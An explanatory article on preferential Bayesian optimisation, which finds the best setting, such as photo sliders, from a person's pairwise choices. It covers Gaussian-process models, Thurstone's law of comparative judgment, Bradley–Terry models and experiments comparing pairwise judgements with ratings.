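# Preferential Bayesian optimisation: finding the best option from pairwise comparisons

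## Finding the best setting when only a person can judge it

Preferential Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best setting of a system when only a person can judge quality. The person sees two versions at a time and picks the better one. A statistical model uses these picks to estimate how much the person would like every possible setting, including untried ones, and a program uses the estimates to choose which two versions to show next. Researchers have built such tools for retouching photographs and animating smoke. *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (Dewancker, Bauer and McCourt, 2018) gives the example of a driverless car, where a passenger can feel whether the ride is comfortable but an engineer can hardly write a formula for comfort.

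### A photograph with two sliders

Suppose someone wants to improve a photograph with two sliders, brightness and warmth (warmth shifts the colours from blue towards orange). Each slider runs from 0 to 1, so a setting is a pair of numbers such as (0.5, 0.7). A computer can show the photograph at any setting almost at once, but it cannot calculate how good the result looks. Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020), in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, call this unknown measure of quality the user's "goodness function", and add that even the user usually does not know what the function looks like before trying some settings.

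Two sliders with only 21 positions each give 441 versions of the photograph and 97,020 possible pairs, far too many to compare when a person will answer perhaps 30 questions. In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (2007), Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh judged that asking more than 50 questions would be unacceptable in a real application.

Many people could find a good setting for two sliders by hand. The task gets harder when there are more sliders and they interact. Brochu and colleagues describe an artist who makes a surface less shiny, finds it too dark, corrects the darkness, and then has to adjust the shine again. Koyama and colleagues' photo tool has 12 sliders, some of which affect shades of red in different ways, and *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) uses the same 12. Two sliders are enough to explain the method,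 though, and their settings are easy to picture as points in a square.

### The ordinary method: a number from every trial

Bayesian optimisation is a search method for trials that take a lot of time or money. It fits a probabilistic model to past results and uses the model to choose the next trial. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, trace it back to 1964 and report that Vizier, a Google service that uses it, has optimised the parameters of more than 70 million problems. A typical early use in robotics was to find the gait that made a robot dog walk fastest. Each trial took time on real hardware and produced a number, the robot's speed.

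In the photograph example, suppose a meter could score any picture for beauty. The computer tries a setting, reads the meter, and updates its model of how the score depends on brightness and warmth. It then applies an *acquisition function*, a rule that rates every possible next trial by how useful its result should be. It tries the setting with the highest rating and repeats the process. Rating untried settings is quick because it needs only the model and no new photograph, so the computer can consider thousands of them between trials.

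The model is usually a *Gaussian process*: a probability distribution over functions that gives every untested setting an expected value and an uncertainty. Its main assumption is that settings close together get similar scores. A formula called the covariance function, or kernel, fixes how similar. One popular choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2θ²),

where d is the distance between the settings x and x′, and θ, the length scale, sets how quickly the similarity fades. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, derive what follows once some scores are in. For an untested setting x,

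expected score = **k**ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹**y**

variance = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹**k**.

Here **y** is the list of scores so far, K holds the similarities among the settings already tried, **k** holds the similarities between those settings and x, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the variance of the meter's error.

For example, suppose the meter is perfect (s = 0), an average picture scores 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and θ is 0.2. The first trial, at (0.5, 0.5), scores 1. A slightly warmer version at (0.5, 0.6) now has an expected score of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.47. We learn almost nothing about the bright, warm version at (0.9, 0.9) because it is so far from the first trial. Its expected score is 0.02, and its standard deviation is still practically 1.

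A common acquisition function for choosing which of the two to try next is expected improvement, the average amount by which a setting would beat the best score so far, counting a shortfall as zero. It is 0.13 for the nearby version and 0.09 for the distant one, so the method tries the nearby version next. The gap is smaller than the expected scores alone would suggest because the distant one's score is more uncertain, which gives it a greater chance of being much higher than expected. By taking both expected score and uncertainty into account, the method divides its trials between refining what already works (exploitation) and looking at unfamiliar regions (exploration).

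This calculation depends on **y**, a list of numbers. The tutorial by Brochu and colleagues states that each evaluation must return a single numerical value. Using numbers also keeps the mathematics simple. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) explains that if the model starts as a Gaussian process and the observation is a number with normally distributed error, the updated model is also a Gaussian process, with exact formulas for its mean and covariance. A win or a loss in a comparison behaves like the toss of a weighted coin. After even one such result, the updated model is no longer a Gaussian process, and the exact formulas no longer apply.

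### When the trial returns only "left" or "right"

No instrument can measure how beautiful a picture is. A person could rate each picture from 1 to 10, but Koyama and colleagues doubt that people can do this consistently, partly because a reliable rating requires some idea of what the other settings could look like. A person can pick the better of two pictures without knowing this.

Preferential Bayesian optimisation therefore changes only what is observed in the ordinary method. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) explains that the function to maximise stays the same, but the only observations are preferences. The function is treated as a *latent utility*, an unobserved number f(x) that the model assigns to each setting x, with higher values for preferred settings. A single query, in which the person sees two options and says which is better, is a *duel*. Usually one option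 is the *candidate*, a new option proposed by the acquisition function, and the other is the *reference point* it is compared with. A reference point is adaptive if it changes as answers come in. Examples are the best setting found so far and the most recently shown option, which *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compares with each new candidate.

What remains is to connect the hidden utilities with the visible answers. People are not perfectly consistent, above all when two pictures are nearly equally good, so the model does not assume that the option with the higher utility always wins. A *link function* turns the difference in utility into a probability of winning. The probit link, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work of 1927, is

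P(x beats x′) = Φ( (f(x) − f(x′)) / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ is the size of the random error in the person's impression of each picture. Equal utilities give 50%. If one photograph is better by σ, it wins 76% of the time, and if it is better by 2σ, 92%. The logistic link, 1 / (1 + e^(−difference)), has much the same S shape and belongs to the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative.

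The formula uses only the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility would not change any prediction about a duel. Doubling σ and all the utilities together would not change the predictions either. A utility of 1.4 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike a speed or a temperature.

The preferential loop has five steps, after a few opening duels to give the model something to start from:

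1. Fit the Gaussian process for the latent utility to all the answers so far. The exact result is out of reach, so the computer calculates an approximation.
2. Choose the reference point, for example the setting with the highest expected utility among those the person has already seen.
3. Choose the candidate by maximising the acquisition function over all settings.
4. Show the two options side by side and record which one the person prefers.
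5. Go back to step 1, or stop if the questions have run out or the person is satisfied, and return the setting with the highest expected utility.

In the photograph task, an opening duel might compare the neutral version (0.5, 0.5) with a brighter, warmer one at (0.7, 0.8). If the person picks the warmer one, the model raises the expected utility at (0.7, 0.8) and lowers it at (0.5, 0.5). The kernel correlates nearby settings, so the expected utility around each point shifts in the same direction, while the dark, cold corner stays nearly as uncertain as before. Because each answer also informs the model about nearby settings, 30 answers can be useful in a square with hundreds of distinguishable settings. If there are no more opening duels, (0.7, 0.8) becomes the reference point, and the next candidate may be an even warmer version or one from a part of the square the person has not seen yet.

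*Regret* measures how much worse the chosen options are than the best one. If b is the best setting and c is the one the search returns, the regret of that choice is f(b) − f(c). We can also add up this shortfall over all queries. For the owner of the photograph, only the final choice matters, because seeing an ugly version during the search does no harm. A company comparing web pages on its live site has reason to care about the sum, because real customers see every bad page.

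Nobody can compute either figure for a real person, because a person's utilities are hidden. Researchers therefore calculate regret on artificial functions with a known maximum, and use other measures when they test with people. In 2007, Brochu and colleagues counted the clicks five subjects needed to find a target among 38 computer-rendered materials. At each step, subjects chose which of two images looked more like the target. One image was always the current favourite. When expected improvement chose the other, subjects needed 8.6 clicks on average. They needed 17.9 when the program picked the material it was most uncertain about, and 18.4 when it drew from a randomised spread of samples. Neither the subjects nor the experimenter knew which rule was running. However, the subjects could see the target, and matching a picture is easier than finding out what one likes.

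### Where the method came from

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, supplied the model, a Gaussian process over unobservable utilities, connected to pairwise preferences through the probit link. They fitted it to existing data and left how to choose the next comparison to future work. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh addressed that question in 2007 with their tool for artists, which Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas adapted to smoke animations with 12 parameters in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design* (2010). Brochu's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Interactive Bayesian optimization*, used "interactive" for all problems in which the feedback comes from a human. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the present name and proposed new rules for choosing duels. Koyama and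 colleagues have since applied the name more broadly, to the earlier tools and to searches in which the person picks one option out of many.

### What the user has to decide

Before the loop can run by itself, someone has to decide several things, starting with where to search. Users of PrefOpt, the software package that Dewancker and colleagues released, first enter the lower and upper limit of every slider. Limits that are too narrow may exclude the best photograph, but if they are too wide, the person will waste duels on nearly black pictures. People often learn the sensible range only by using the tool. In the smoke project, users soon wanted to fix some parameters and restrict others, so Brochu and colleagues let them.

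The hardest decision is probably the length scale θ, which expresses how far a slider must move before the person's opinion is likely to change. In principle, the computer can estimate it from the answers. Brochu and colleagues tried this in the 2007 project but had too few answers to do it reliably, so they set the values by rules of thumb. For the smoke animations, even their best hand-set values were not good enough, so they learned the values from earlier users' sessions. This method can't be used for a program's first user. For the photograph, a θ of 0.2 would mean that the person's opinion of one setting is almost no guide to their opinion of another 0.6 away, and someone has to judge whether that is plausible. The error size σ requires a similar judgement about how often the person will pick the worse picture. The choice between the probit and the logistic link matters less.

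The user also chooses the acquisition function, the rule for the reference point, the opening duels, the form of the question, and when to stop. The 2007 tool had four opening duels. PrefOpt accepts "no difference" as an answer, and the smoke tool shows four animations at once because users felt that pairs were inefficient. The smoke tool continues until the animator is satisfied, but the owner of the photograph might decide in advance to stop after 30 duels.

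Finally, someone has to decide whose taste counts. The basic loop has a single utility function, which Koyama and colleagues assume does not change during the session. If two people with different tastes took turns with the photograph, the model would treat their disagreement as random error by one inconsistent person.

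## Thurstone's law: how comparisons become measurements

The link function comes from a theory of why a person shown the same two photographs twice may choose a different one the second time. Psychologists had long measured sensation in just-noticeable differences, the smallest differences a person can reliably perceive, and treated them as equal steps. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started instead from people's inconsistency. Perfectly consistent answers would reveal only the order of two options, but when answers vary, their frequencies also show how far apart the options are. A photograph that wins 95% of its duels against another is further ahead than one that wins 55%.

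### An impression that fluctuates

Thurstone supposed that when a person judges a specimen, such as a piece of handwriting or a shade of grey, they react to its quality through some process, which he called the *discriminal process*. He left open whether this process was mental, chemical or electrical. Its important feature is that it fluctuates, so the same photograph can make a slightly better impression on one viewing than on the next.

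The most common impression is the photograph's scale value, S, which corresponds to the latent utility in PBO. Thurstone called the distance between one impression and S the discriminal deviation, and the standard deviation of all the impressions the discriminal dispersion, σ. An ambiguous photograph, which gives the same person very different impressions from day to day, has a large dispersion.

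In a duel the person forms two impressions, a and b, and picks the photograph with the higher one. The difference a − b changes from one duel to the next. If the impressions follow a normal curve, so does their difference. Its average is S₁ − S₂, and the usual rule for the variance of a difference gives its spread. The first photograph wins whenever the difference is above zero, so its win rate shows how many standard deviations the average lies above zero. This yields the law:

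S₁ − S₂ = z √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two photographs, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions. The number z is the first photograph's win rate converted to standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The symbol r is the correlation between the two deviations in the same duel, which is positive if both photographs tend to look better than usual at the same moment.

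### The five cases

Nobody can use the law in this general form, because each new pair of photographs adds its own unknown r, and there are always more unknowns than observed win rates. Thurstone therefore described five cases, most of which simplify the one before.

| Case | Assumption | Left to estimate for n photographs |
|---|---|---|
| I | One person judges every pair many times, without ties, and r is the same for all pairs | n − 1 scale values, n − 1 dispersions, and r |
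| II | Many people judge each pair once, and their impressions of each photograph follow a normal curve | The same as in Case I |
| III | r is zero | n − 1 scale values and n − 1 dispersions |
| IV | The dispersions differ only a little, so S₁ − S₂ ≈ 0.707 z(σ₁ + σ₂) | The same as in Case III, with easier arithmetic |
| V | All dispersions are equal, so S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 zσ | n − 1 scale values |

The counts are n − 1 because one photograph serves as the zero of the scale and its dispersion as the unit. Case I needs at least five photographs, which give ten win rates for nine unknowns. Case II bears on whose taste counts. Thurstone thought it was safe to use for a group as long as prejudices for or against some feature did not split the group. A family in which half the members love warm colours and half hate them would break this assumption.

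PBO uses Case V, since its probit link is the Case V equation solved for the win rate. Recent work has kept this link. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) divides the utility difference by √2σ, and *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) builds on the same probit model. Thurstone, however, recommended Case V for "rather coarse scaling", warned against assuming equal dispersions without a test, and expected Case IV to be the most useful. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), a guide to software for analysing such data, attributes the adoption of Case V to its ease of calculation.

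Another of Thurstone's papers, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives an example in which Case V misjudges the gaps between specimens. Its three specimens are increasingly ambiguous, with B's dispersion 1.5 times A's and C's 1.5 times B's. B beats A in 71% of comparisons, and C beats B equally often. Case V would therefore make the two gaps equal, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. The same error could occur with the photograph if the owner has a settled opinion of ordinary versions but wavers over very warm ones.

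The damage may be limited if only one option has an unusual dispersion. Mosteller (1951) showed that this misplaces only that option and leaves the others correctly spaced. But his result applies when every option has its own free scale value. In PBO the kernel ties neighbouring options together, so an error at one would also shift the estimates around it.

### Three photographs on one scale

Suppose the photograph has three versions: a warm, bright one (A), the neutral one (B) and a cold, dark one (C). Over many duels, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 84% of the time. On the normal curve, these rates correspond to z values of about 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. If the unit of the scale is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions, these z values are also the gaps between the versions, so C can be placed at 0, B at 0.5 and A at 1.0.

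The third win rate is a check on the other two. If A is 0.5 above B and B is 0.5 above C, then A is 1.0 above C, and a gap of 1.0 predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, as observed. If A had beaten C 95% of the time, that win rate would have implied a gap of 1.6, and no placement of the three options on a line could have reproduced all three rates.

As with any latent utility, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. We could put B at 0, with A at 0.5 and C at −0.5. In Thurstone's preferred unit, the dispersion of a single photograph, C, B and A sit at 0, 0.7 and 1.4. So "A is twice as good as B" has no meaning, and we cannot tell from the numbers whether any of the photographs is good, because three bad versions could produce the same scale. We also cannot compare two people's scales directly. If one person's gap between A and C is twice another's, the first may care more about warmth or may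 answer more consistently.

The win rate rises smoothly from 50% as the difference in quality grows, so there is no sharp threshold below which a person sees nothing. The just-noticeable difference therefore depends on the win rate chosen as reliable. On the first scale above, it is 0.67 for a win rate of 75% and 1.28 for 90%. Two options can also look different without differing in quality. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) gives the example of a blurred image and a grainy one, which a viewer can tell apart at a glance and still find equally bad.

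Thurstone's procedure needs many duels. With 100 repeats of a duel that one side wins 69% of the time, the estimated gap of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.13. Reaching that precision for the three photographs would take 300 duels, ten times as many as the owner is willing to answer. Estimates are even less precise for lopsided pairs. With the same number of repeats, the standard error is three times as large at a win rate of 99% as at 55%, and if one side wins every time, the formula gives no finite gap.

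PBO avoids the need to repeat each comparison many times by running the law in the other direction. Thurstone used observed win rates to estimate scale values. A PBO program uses the law to calculate how probable each possible utility function makes the person's answers. It does not need a win rate for any pair, and it may never show the same pair twice. The Gaussian process makes up for the missing repeats by using information from duels between neighbouring settings.

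### The logistic alternative

The Bradley–Terry model starts from a positive strength w for each option:

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B).

In the Bradley–Terry model, each option's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, so an option twice as strong as its rival wins two duels out of three. If utility is the logarithm of strength, this rule becomes the logistic link. To combine two comparisons, Bradley–Terry multiplies their odds, while Thurstone's model adds their gaps in standard deviations. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C equally often, the odds are about 2.2 to 1 in each case, so Bradley–Terry predicts that A should beat C at about 5 to 1, or 83% of the time. Thurstone's probit link gives 84%. Even if the two 69% rates were known exactly, it would take about 10,000 duels between A and C to tell the models apart.

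*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) describes how the logistic formula of the Bradley–Terry model follows from Thurstone's account if the errors in the impressions have a double-exponential distribution instead of a normal one. The same assumption covers choices among more than two options, where each option's probability of winning is proportional to its strength. According to the guide to the bpcs package, Bradley–Terry is preferable because it gives nearly the same estimates as Case V and is easier to compute.

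The models differ most in how likely they make upsets. If both are matched to give the better photograph a 69% chance of winning at a gap of 0.5, then at a gap of 3 it loses about 1 duel in 740 under the probit link and 1 in 130 under the logistic one. The probit model therefore gives a mistaken click on a clearly worse photograph a much lower probability, and such a click shifts its estimates further. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* cites earlier work by Stern suggesting that the choice of error distribution hardly matters in applications, but finds that it can significantly affect how well the parameters can be estimated. The choice matters little for 30 duels between photographs of similar quality.

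### Why shared error cancels

The best theoretical argument for comparisons rests on the correlation r. Thurstone's example was an observer in a generous mood, who sees a little more excellence than usual in both handwriting specimens. The two deviations rise together, so r is positive and the term −2rσ₁σ₂ makes the difference less variable.

Suppose A is better than B by 1. Each impression has its own random error with a standard deviation of 1. The person's general standard also drifts between sessions, with a standard deviation of 2. If the person rates A in one session and B in another, each rating has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5. The difference between the ratings has a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16, so A receives the higher rating with probability Φ(1/3.16), or 62%.

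Now the person sees both photographs side by side. The drift adds the same amount to both impressions, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Only the two independent errors remain, with a combined variance of 2, and A wins with probability Φ(1/1.41), or 76%. The law gives the same variance, since both dispersions are √5 and r is 4/5, so 5 + 5 − 2 × 0.8 × 5 = 2. To do as well with separate ratings, the person would have to rate each photograph in five different sessions and average the ratings.

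Brochu and colleagues note in their tutorial that a rating scale varies from user to user, shifts over time, and may depend heavily on the first few examples. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) note in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* that comparing pairs of students' essays, instead of marking them, cancels the difference between severe and lenient examiners in the same way.

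PBO can use this without a new formula. Thurstone's Case V sets r to zero, but Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that the method works unchanged for any constant r. The σ in the probit link then stands only for the error that the two photographs do not share, so in the example σ is 1 instead of √5.

The advantage of duels comes from judging the two photographs together, which a person can also do with ratings. Someone who rates A and B in the same session, with the same drift in both ratings, also puts them in the right order 76% of the time. Ratings become less reliable when a search compares the score of the third photograph with that of the twenty-fifth, after the person's standard has drifted. Duels also lose accuracy when the two options cannot appear at once, as when a passenger takes two car rides one after the other. If the drift during the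 first ride has a correlation of only 0.5 with the drift during the second, the passenger puts the rides in the right order 66% of the time instead of 76%.

Without drift, a comparison only discards information. Ratings of 7.1 and 7.0 become "left is better", and so do ratings of 9 and 2. Suppose ratings and duels have the same independent error of 1, and we want to estimate the gap between two photographs. If the true gap is 1, we need about 1.9 duels for every pair of ratings to reach the same precision. If the gap is 3, we need about nine, because the better photograph wins nearly every time and the answers hardly depend on how much better it is.

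Showing two options together can also add error. A very warm photograph may make the one beside it look colder than it would alone. When one impression goes up as the other goes down, r is negative and the difference becomes more variable. With σ = 1 and r = −0.5, a gap of 1 gives a win rate of 72% instead of 76%. Thurstone expected this contrast effect to be strong for weights and shades of grey and slight for complex things such as handwriting. Photographs are complex too, but judging their brightness is close to judging shades of grey. Whether duels are better than ratings for a given task therefore depends on the sizes of the drift and the contrast, which the law does not specify.

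### What the law does not prove

Thurstone's law is a measurement model that turns comparisons into distances on a scale, provided the comparisons fit its assumptions. It made it possible to measure qualities for which no physical instrument exists, such as the excellence of handwriting. It does not show that people compare more reliably than they rate. Thurstone's paper contains no experiment in which people did both, and its equations would hold equally well for very unreliable judges, who would have a larger σ.

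Researchers often cite Thurstone's law as if it showed that people judge more consistently when comparing items than when rating them. In *Comparative Separation*, which describes a method for checking whether software treats groups of people fairly, Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) write that the law "established that humans are more reliable and consistent" in comparisons than in ratings. On that basis, they accept a test that needs twice as many compared pairs as individually labelled items to reach the same statistical power. *Comparative judgement in education research* likewise cites Thurstone's 1927 work for the assumption that people are consistent in relative judgements and inconsistent in absolute ones.

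Kelly and colleagues found that researchers in educational assessment who call the superiority of comparisons well established rarely cite anything except Thurstone or the psychologist Donald Laming. Laming did argue that all judgements are comparisons, but he added that they are "little better than ordinal". Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, objected to being counted among those who take the method's validity for granted, because they had tested it, for example by checking scores from comparisons against ordinary marks. They agreed that validity has to be shown by experiment, and so does any advantage over ratings.

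PBO papers most often support the same claim by citing prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Brochu and colleagues write in their tutorial that preferences are "often more accurate than ratings", and cite prospect theory as a model built on evidence that human perception is attuned to differences rather than absolute magnitudes. Later PBO papers have repeated the argument.

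Kahneman and Tversky (1984) described prospect theory as a treatment of risky choice. In the theory, people value outcomes as changes from a starting position, usually the status quo. In their example, a person with wealth W who bets $20 on a coin toss normally thinks of the outcomes as winning or losing $20, rather than as having W + $20 or W − $20.

This gives some reason to distrust a lone rating. If people judge by differences, then someone who rates a single photograph must be comparing it with something the researcher can't identify, perhaps the previous photograph or a vague idea of a good one. But the citation does not support a stronger claim, because choosing between two photographs involves no risk, and a theory of how people value gains and losses does not show whether ratings contain more error than choices.

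Prospect theory also conflicts with the basic PBO model, which gives each setting one utility, whatever the other option is. If the value of an outcome depends on where a person starts from, the value of a photograph may depend on which version the person is used to or sees beside it. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work by Tversky and Kahneman both for people's weakness at absolute judgement and for the biases that can distort choices. The shared-drift calculation is a better argument for duels than prospect theory, because anyone can check whether its conditions hold in a particular task.

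### What a PBO model takes over from Thurstone

A PBO program that uses Case V also adopts its assumptions. The first is that the person has one stable scale. Everything that matters about a photograph has to fit into a single number, and that number must not change during the session. Ou and colleagues point out that people may change their objective partway through. If the owner decides after 15 duels that the picture should look like evening, the first 15 answers reflect a preference the owner no longer has, and the model cannot detect the change.

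The second assumption is that the errors are normal and equally large everywhere. For one observer, Thurstone treated normality as part of the definition of the scale. We stretch or compress the scale until the observer's impressions of a photograph form a normal curve. The assumption can still fail, because the same stretching has to work for all the other photographs too. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, also from 1927, Thurstone reported that the curve fitted reasonably well in most experiments but failed for certain stimuli. An owner who answers 30 questions gives far too little data to test the assumption.

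The model also assumes that the answers are independent once the utilities are fixed, so their probabilities can be multiplied. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the field, questions this assumption when the same people make all the comparisons. An owner who remembers choosing the warm version a minute ago may choose it again to be consistent, and the model would count the second answer as independent evidence. Thurstone's law also does not allow for "I can't tell", because any difference between impressions, however small, produces a winner. A program that accepts ties therefore needs an extra parameter.

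Finally, the model assumes a consistent ordering. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the lower of the other two win rates, and, with equal errors, at least as high as the higher one. A person who judges one pair by its colours and another by its shadows can break this rule, but a single contradiction is only weak evidence of that. With the win rates of 69% for A over B, 69% for B over C and 84% for A over C, one duel for each pair will produce a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, about 16% of the time, even when the person fits the model perfectly.

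## Comparisons or ratings: what the experiments show

Thurstone's law leaves open whether people judge more reliably in duels than in ratings. Researchers have tested this on city distances, medical scans, school essays and photographs, using four different measures. *Agreement* is how often two people, or one person on two occasions, give the same answer. *Accuracy* is how close the answers come to a known truth. *Speed* can mean the time per answer or the time to finish the whole job. *Information per answer* is how much one answer reduces uncertainty about the utilities.

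A format can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the owner of the photograph always clicked on the brighter version because bright images catch the eye, the choices from two sessions would agree perfectly, but they would give the program little information about which version the owner wants to hang on a wall.

### Fewer mistakes, but less information per answer

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to give a number for each item or to say which item in a pair had the higher value. To score both groups the same way, they converted the numbers into comparisons. For example, if someone put one face at 40 years and the next at 35, they counted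 this as judging the first person older. Two equal numbers counted as half an error.

| Task | Errors, pairs | Errors, numbers | Median time, pairs | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
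| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The search results and taglines have no correct answer, so their "errors" are the share of answers on which participants disagreed. The times are for the whole task, and because a duel covers two items, they do not measure how long a single answer took.

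Participants made fewer errors with pairs than with numbers in all seven tasks. The shared drift described in the previous section explains little of this, because the researchers compared only consecutive answers by the same person, whose standard had hardly any time to shift. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two items by scoring each and then comparing the scores. Effort may also have played a part, since everyone earned 20 cents but the number version of the spelling task took more than three times as long, which gave those participants more reason to hurry.

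The benefit was largest for distances between cities, perhaps because many people know which of two journeys is longer but cannot say how long either is. It was only 2 percentage points for the taglines and 5 for the search results, the two tasks that ask for an opinion, as the photograph does. However, people with different tastes will disagree in any format, so these two figures may understate how much comparing pairs reduces the error in one person's answers.

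Shah and colleagues cite *Absolute identification by relative judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) to support the view that comparing is easier than scoring. The paper studies a related task, absolute identification, in which someone is given a stimulus, such as a tone, and has to say which member of a known set it was. It proposes that people do this by relating each stimulus to the one before. This theory makes the advantage of pairwise comparisons more plausible, but the paper does not test them against ratings.

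Against their lower error rate, duels have the disadvantage that they discard information, and Shah and colleagues worked out when the lower error makes up for this. In their model, a rating is the item's quality plus a normal error with standard deviation σ_c. A duel follows Thurstone's Case V, and σ_o is the standard deviation of the error in the difference. Suppose people give n answers, spread evenly over d items. For large n, the best possible method then has a worst-case squared error per item of

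ratings: dσ_c² / n

duels: between 0.0008κ · dσ_o² / n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o² / n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), Φ is again the cumulative normal curve, and B is the furthest any item's quality can lie from the average. κ is close to its maximum of 1/4 when the items differ little compared with the error. It approaches zero when the differences are so large that one side nearly always wins.

Both estimation errors shrink in proportion to d/n, so which format is better depends on the noise in people's answers and the spread of the qualities, not on how many questions they answer. But the theorem barely narrows down the threshold. Even with κ at its maximum, it guarantees that duels are better only if σ_o is less than about a ninth of σ_c, and that ratings are better only if σ_o is more than about 70 times σ_c. The previous section's calculation of how many duels are needed to match a pair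 of ratings for a given gap is more useful in practice.

The researchers also tested how well each format recovers the true values. For three of the tasks, they repeatedly drew five people at random from each group, fitted the matching model to their answers, and rescaled the estimates and the truth to run from −1 to 1. Over 100 draws, the average squared error for the distances was 0.17 with duels and 0.33 with numbers, and for the piano notes it was 0.44 with duels and 0.51 with numbers. Numbers did slightly better for the spelling mistakes, at 0.350 against 0.358, but this difference is far smaller than the standard deviation between draws, which was 0.12 for duels and 0.21 for numbers. Duels put the items in a more accurate order in all three tasks.

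This test gave both formats the same number of people, which favours the slower one. In the time that five people took to count spelling mistakes, about 18 could have compared the paragraphs.

The choice of pairs also matters. If the items fall into two groups and only one compared pair links them, Shah and colleagues' upper bound on the error grows with the cube of the number of items instead of the square, because only comparisons of that pair provide information about the distance between the groups.

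The choice of format may hardly matter if people's errors are similar in both. In simulations in *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), using only comparisons, only ratings or a mixture of the two recovered the true scores almost equally well for the same budget, though comparisons did slightly better. The paper also describes a setting in which the mixture beats both. But a simulation has to assume how large people's errors are, and the size of those errors differed greatly between Shah and colleagues' tasks.

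### Image quality: agreement, accuracy and time

Judging image quality is closer to the photograph task. Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012), in *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, used ten scenes with people, animals, buildings and nature. They processed each scene in two ways, compression and sharpening, at three strengths. Seventeen people rated the images on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent", seeing each image either alone or with the original. Another 11 people judged pairs. In one version they picked the better image, and in the other they also marked on a line how much better it was. Everyone repeated the experiment three times on different days.

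Forced choice between two images had the smallest measurement variance and was the most time-efficient method for a moderate number of versions. It needs more trials than rating. Six versions of a scene, for example, make 15 pairs but need only seven ratings, including one for the original. Comparing pairs still takes less time than rating to reach the same sensitivity, according to *Assessing image quality*, a set of University of Cambridge lecture slides that draws on the study.

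Mantiuk and colleagues call forced choice the most accurate method because its results had a small variance, but that shows only that the answers were consistent. Viewing conditions also differed, since people who rated images saw each one for three seconds and voted after it had disappeared, while those who made forced choices could look as long as they liked. Mantiuk and colleagues also note that observers tend to use a separate rating scale for each scene. The owner of one photograph has only one scene to rate, so ratings may work better for them than for these observers.

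In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues (2024) tested five radiologists and a trainee on abdominal scans from 25 patients. The researchers added artificial noise to some scans to create two sets of 50, one with large and one with small differences in quality. Each observer scored both sets from 1 to 5, and also ranked them by repeatedly choosing the better of two scans. Comparing all 1,225 pairs in a set would have taken too long, so a sorting algorithm cut the number to about 220 by inferring that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

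The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when observers agree completely. It was 0.67 with scores and 0.79 with pairs for the set with large differences, and 0.28 with scores and 0.56 with pairs for the set with small differences. The 95% intervals overlap in both cases, but the improvement was greater where the scans were harder to tell apart, which fits the theory that duels are most informative for small gaps.

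Part of the improvement comes from the researchers' choice of correlation, which falls when some observers are stricter than others, as several were. Each observer's ranking of the 50 scans has an average rank of 25.5, so strictness cannot affect it. Removing differences in strictness is useful for a panel of radiologists, but it doesn't matter for one person working on one photograph.

When only one person is judging, it matters more whether that person gives the same answers again. The two sets shared 25 scans, which each observer judged twice, at least two weeks apart. Four of the six observers were more consistent with pairs than with ratings, and the largest gain was from 0.27 to 0.83. One observer's consistency stayed about the same, and another's fell from 0.34 to 0.08.

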